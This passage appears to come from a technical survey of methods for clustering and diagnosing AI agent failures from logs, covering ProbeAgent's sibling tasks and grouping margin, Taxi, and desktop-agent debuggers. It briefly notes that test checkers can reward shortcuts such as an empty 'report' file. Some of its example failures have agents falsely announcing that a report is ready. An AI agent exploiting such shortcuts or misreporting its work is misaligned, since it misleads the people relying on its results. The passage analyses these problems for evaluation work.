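Other systems group failures from logs without rerunning anything. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) groups videos of robot failures and car crashes. It clusters written explanations instead of images because two videos can look alike but show different mistakes. The program starts at the moment of failure and works outwards, keeping only frames that differ noticeably from the last one it kept. A model that handles images and text then infers a cause. A second language model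 sorts the explanations into groups several times, with reworded instructions, and merges the results into one list.

The explanations agreed with those of experts 76% of the time on 100 simulated kitchen videos and 57% of the time on 30 real videos. The merged list still covered all eight of the experts' failure types for this collection. A list of groups can therefore be complete even if many failures are in the wrong group, which would make the count for each group unreliable. Language models judged both the agreement and the coverage, and Gupta and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

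They also used the groups to choose data for further training. A robot that navigated offices often hit thin objects and blank walls, and it failed in 46% of the sampled runs. After further training on 40,000 examples from places with such features, it failed in 18%. The same number of examples collected evenly reduced the rate only to 34%, so targeting accounts for 16 of the 28 percentage points. This doesn't show that the named groups were necessary. A simpler method to compare against would be collecting the same amount of data wherever the robot had crashed, without explaining the crashes.

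*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival for logs with millions of steps, where having a language model read every run is too expensive. The system computes an embedding for each step and can group the steps with k-means. A language model then names each cluster after reading only a small sample from it.

One cluster in Rival's own logs contained searches that found nothing because a faulty tool treated valid search patterns as if they matched no text. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks, so a list of failed tasks would have missed many of these runs. Similarly, a list of misclassified photographs would have missed most of the tagged horses. Another cluster contained nearly identical login failures from many unrelated runs, all caused by one revoked credential.

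Taxi's five production cases are anecdotes, and Dar presents them as such. They don't show how many clusters were misleading, or whether a simpler method would have found the same faults. An engineer could probably have found the revoked credential by counting error messages.

In an analysis of public data, four models judged 2,737 security warnings about computer code, and all four were wrong on 574 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 120. But 265 of the 574 came from a single software project, where the answer key may be wrong. Without that project, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65 or so. Taxi's clusters also included correct judgements, so Dar could compare accuracy between subjects, which gives better evidence of a weakness than a cluster of errors alone. The models were right about a quarter of the time on warnings about web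 pages' front-end code, and nearly 90% of the time on code that they had identified as third-party or not in use.

### Checking the test before blaming the agent

ProbeAgent checks an explanation by giving the agent a new task, which neither of the other two systems does. But the new task can itself be faulty. For example, the checker might look for the report in the wrong folder, and then every agent would seem to have failed to save it.

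Each ProbeAgent test has an instruction, a checker, a reference solution and an environment with files and tools. The first check is that the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. A language model then reads the instruction and the checker to see whether they agree. In 1,451 rounds of test building, the first check rejected 349 candidates and the language model rejected another 638. The problem it found most often, in 565 rounds, was that the checker would reward a shortcut. For example, a checker might accept any file called "report", even an empty one.

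Huang and colleagues inspected 20 accepted environments by hand and still found six with flaws. One had a wrong expected answer, and five were ambiguous about the format. Some checkers, for instance, required exact spacing that the instruction never mentioned. This small sample is compatible with a true share of flawed environments from about 15% to 52%. An agent can fail for a real reason in a flawed environment, so the share of false failures may be much lower. In a separate classification of 940 failures, only 1.9% were attributed to formatting and 3.1% to the software around the model.

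After a failed run, a language model reads the trajectory and writes an explanation in four parts. For the missing report, they might be:

- the error: the agent did not save the report;
- the point in the task: after it had computed the total;
- the trigger, or condition under which the error arises: the task requires a file;
- the correction: write the file before stopping.

One run can contain several errors, each with its own explanation. Huang and colleagues started from 14 existing tasks and tested 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. They collected 1,244 failures with explanations in 347 generated environments.

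### Sibling tasks

The agent may have skipped the save for a reason peculiar to that task, even though the explanation above fits the trajectory. ProbeAgent therefore builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. One sibling might ask the agent to query a database and save the answer as a JSON file. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a language model judges whether it makes the same mistake. A different mistake, such as a wrong total or a failed attempt to save, doesn't count.

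ProbeAgent counts a sibling once, however many attempts at it show the error. It plans three siblings for each new kind of failure. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out:

| Result | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs | In at least two thirds of three or more siblings | 20 (17%) |
| Recurs weakly | In some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 (22%) |
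| Never recurs | In none of three or more siblings | 48 (40%) |
| Too few tests | Fewer than three siblings | 25 (21%) |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only about a fifth met the criterion. An engineer who trusted all 94 would have spent much of her effort on mistakes she might not see again.

The categories are rough because they rest on few attempts. Suppose an agent forgets to save in one out of five attempts at tasks that require a file. In three attempts at each of three siblings, this error would meet the criterion for recurrence about 48% of the time and would never appear about 13% of the time. An error that occurs in one out of 20 attempts would never appear about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues call errors that never recur "task-specific", but some of them may just be rare.

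Recurrence also doesn't prove that the suspected trigger is right. Perhaps the agent stops early because the task is long, and would stop just as early if it only had to print the total on the screen. If the sibling tasks are long too, the missing save will recur in them, and the file requirement will look like the trigger. Sibling tasks keep the suspected cause and change the rest, so an engineer also needs a test like Errudite's distractor test, which removed the suspected cause and kept everything else. Here she could add tasks of the same length that don't require a file, and see whether the agent finishes them.

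### How a chain of similar failures becomes one group

ProbeAgent also groups failures by comparing their explanations. It combines a summary of each failure with the parts of its explanation and computes an embedding of the combined text. The embeddings are all similar because every text describes an agent failing at a task. In a small test on 12 failures of three known types, the average similarity was 0.70 within a type and 0.66 between types. Subtracting the average embedding of all failures widened this gap from 0.05 to 0.16.

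ProbeAgent then links pairs of failures. It sets two thresholds by asking a language model about a sample of pairs. The model judges that at least 90% of the sampled pairs above the upper threshold have the same cause, and that at least 98% of those below the lower threshold have different causes. ProbeAgent links every pair above the upper threshold and none below the lower one. For pairs in between, it asks the model about each failure's nearest neighbours.

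The simplest way to form groups is to put all failures that are connected by links together. But a chain of reasonable links can join failures that have nothing to do with each other. Consider four missing reports:

- A: the agent adds up the sales figures and stops without saving the report.
- B: the agent gets the total from a database and announces that the report is ready, but never saved it.
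- C: the agent tries to save the report, the attempt fails, and it announces that the report is ready.
- D: the agent tries to save the report, the attempt fails, and it gives up.

Failures A and B both involve an omitted save, B and C both involve a false announcement, and C and D both involve a failed save. Suppose the similarity is 0.7 for A–B and C–D, 0.6 for B–C, 0.2 for A–C and B–D, and 0 for A–D. If the program links every pair above 0.57, all four failures form one group. Yet telling the agent to save its work would help with A but not with D.

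ProbeAgent therefore limits how spread out a group can be. The average similarity between the members must exceed the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by at least a margin, μ:

average inside − highest outside ≥ μ

The average similarity over the six pairs in this example is 0.4. If a fifth failure has a similarity of 0.45 to D, the difference is −0.05, which is below the μ of 0.02, so the group fails. The program then removes the weakest link, B–C, which leaves {A, B} and {C, D}. The similarity within each pair is 0.7, and the similarity to its closest outsider is 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is above μ, so the program keeps an "omitted save" group and a "failed save" group.

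Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on 961 failures. Setting μ to 0.05 produced 505 groups, while removing the limit produced 23, one of which contained 650 failures. Both versions used the same links, so every link in the group of 650 had met the same standard. Checking that pairs of failures are similar is evidently not enough to make a coherent group.

The limit also mattered more than the language model's judgments about pairs. The full method used the model to judge 7,449 pairs. A version that linked pairs by a single similarity threshold, without using the model, produced 500 groups and scored practically the same at describing new failures (92.1% compared with 91.8%). Removing the limit lowered that score to 78.0%, and to 70.7% in a second evaluation.

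To compute this score, Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. They used a language model to match each held-out failure to a group's description, then to judge whether it had the same cause as one member of that group. The score leaves out failures that match no description, so a method could score well with very narrow descriptions that rarely apply to new failures.

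### A description has to exclude near misses

For each group, a language model writes a description of the shared error. ProbeAgent accepts the description only if it fits every member of the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. A language model again judges the fit. ProbeAgent would reject "The report is missing" because it fits C and D as well as A and B, but "Stops after computing the total without trying to save the report" passes. Exceptions in ripple-down rules must meet a similar requirement.

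Unlike ripple-down rules, which compare the misclassified case with correct ones, ProbeAgent compares failures only with other failures. One accepted description, based on four failures, concerns agents that keep researching until the run ends when they are supposed to produce a JSON file. Agents may have delivered JSON files in many other runs, or also kept researching until the end when the task called for a different format. As with the photographs of zebras and people, a group made up only of failures has no error rate. To find out whether JSON matters, an engineer would have to compare the agent's success rate on JSON tasks with its rate on otherwise similar tasks that don't require JSON.

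With μ at 0.02, the 1,244 failures formed 565 groups. Of these, 536 received an accepted description, and the other 29 had none that met both conditions. 361 of the groups contained a single failure, so at least 332 of the accepted descriptions cover only one failure each. These descriptions may be accurate, but they aren't yet evidence of a pattern.

Sibling tests could supply that evidence, but 404 of the groups had none linked to them, and only 33 were linked to an error that met the criterion for recurrence. The failures also came from a narrow range of tasks. In a breakdown covering 16 of the 22 agents, five of the starting tasks accounted for about 94% of the groups, and one banking-support task accounted for 162 groups.

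Two people checked the descriptions for a sample of 30 failures. They saw each failure once with its own group's description and once with a similar group's, without knowing which was which. They accepted 28 and 26 of the correct descriptions, and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives. This is encouraging, but the 83% rejection rate is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 93%. They judged only whether a description fit a failure, so their answers are not evidence that the sibling tests correctly identified recurring errors.

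GPT-5.6 Sol gave those verdicts, and the same language model also built and reviewed the tests, explained the failures, compared them and wrote the descriptions. If it tends to mistake a failed save for an omitted one, it may write the wrong explanation, repeat the mistake when judging the sibling runs and approve a description that contains it. Having people or a different model judge a sample of the sibling runs would help detect this.

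### The number of groups depends on the settings

The margin μ has a large effect on how many weaknesses an agent appears to have. With μ at 0.2, the difference of 0.1 in the example would be too small, and ProbeAgent would split both pairs into single failures. Real data behave similarly:

| Failures | μ | Groups | Groups with two or more failures | Groups shared by several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
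| 961 | 0.05 | 505 | 124 | 11 |
| 961 | 0.20 | 665 | 38 | 0 |
| 1,244 | 0.02 | 565 | 204 | 27 |
| 1,244 | 0.05 | 659 | about 165 | 13 |

Changing μ from 0.05 to 0.02 doubles the number of failure types that different agents seem to share. The score on held-out failures barely changes (89.3% compared with 88.5%), so we can't use it to decide which number is right. Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 for their main analysis partly because it gave more shared groups. That is reasonable for finding common problems, but it makes 27 a poor estimate of how many failure types the agents share.

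Comparisons can hold across values of μ even when the counts change. Pairs of agents that differed only in the model version or the software around it shared more groups of failures than other pairs did, both with μ at 0.02 (an average of 0.67 per pair versus 0.19) and with μ at 0.05 (0.44 versus 0.07). However, only nine pairs were related in this way.

The embedding can matter as much as the threshold. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) clustered 331 programs from a competition for agents that handle industrial maintenance. The programs were competition entries, not failures, but grouping them raises the same difficulty. In one half of the competition, teams could change only how the agent planned its work. One algorithm sorted the 210 planning programs into seven clusters and left out 32% as noise. Patel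 and colleagues also divided these programs into five clusters, then repeated the analysis with a second embedding model. Two of the five clusters kept none of their central examples under the second model, and the paper calls them artefacts of the embedding.

They also computed a silhouette score, which compares how close items are to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and for the planning programs it stayed below 0.12 for any number of clusters from two to ten. In the other half of the competition, where teams changed how the agent carried out a fixed plan, the algorithm found three tight clusters and left out under 2% of the programs. Each of these clusters kept at least one central example under the second embedding. An engineer can run the same check on failures with little effort, and should be wary of any cluster that disappears when she changes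 the embedding or moves the threshold slightly.

### Finding the step where things went wrong

Grouping failures starts with explaining each one, and people don't always agree on the explanations. Zhang and colleagues collected 204 failed runs in which agents operated a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. For each run, two trained researchers separately marked the earliest step that introduced the decisive mistake and chose one of 30 error types. They agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of the runs, on the error type in 85.8%, and on one of five broader categories in 94.6%. Independent agreement may be lower, because both researchers could see a machine-generated diagnosis.

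Automatic diagnosis was much less reliable. On the 144 runs by one agent, the best debugger chose the same step as the researchers in 29.2% of cases, and the same step and error type in 19.4%. It placed the error in the right broad category about half the time. These figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, so they may understate what the newer model in ProbeAgent can do. They are still a good reason to treat a language model's explanation of a long run as a guess until somebody has tested it.

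Zhang and colleagues also let a language model invent its own error types, adding, splitting and merging them as it worked through the failures. They did this four times, with the failures in a different random order each time. No type name appeared in more than one of the four lists. Because different names can describe the same thing, a second model matched the types in each list to the researchers' 30 types, and each list recovered 15% to 28% of them. Only one run got through all 144 failures, while the others stopped after about 50, so part of the disagreement must come from the runs having seen different failures. But the complete run had reached 40 types and was still adding more, which suggests that seeing more failures would not soon have settled the list.

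An imperfect diagnosis may still help with a repair. In one experiment, an agent resumed 144 tasks that it had failed after 50 steps. It completed 18 without a diagnosis, 31 with a machine's diagnosis and 42 with a person's. The diagnosis may not explain all of the improvement over 18, because the agents with a diagnosis also received automatic descriptions of the screen after each action. Giving an agent the same screen descriptions and a diagnosis of an unrelated failure would show how much the right diagnosis contributes.

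A further version could look up earlier failures, each stored with the condition that triggered it, the action that failed and the action that should have replaced it. The debugger is instructed to compare each stored trigger with the present situation and to ignore the case if they don't match. This method is close to case-based reasoning in its original form, because the stored cases include solutions. This version completed 37 tasks, only six more than with the machine's diagnosis alone, so the gain may be due to chance.
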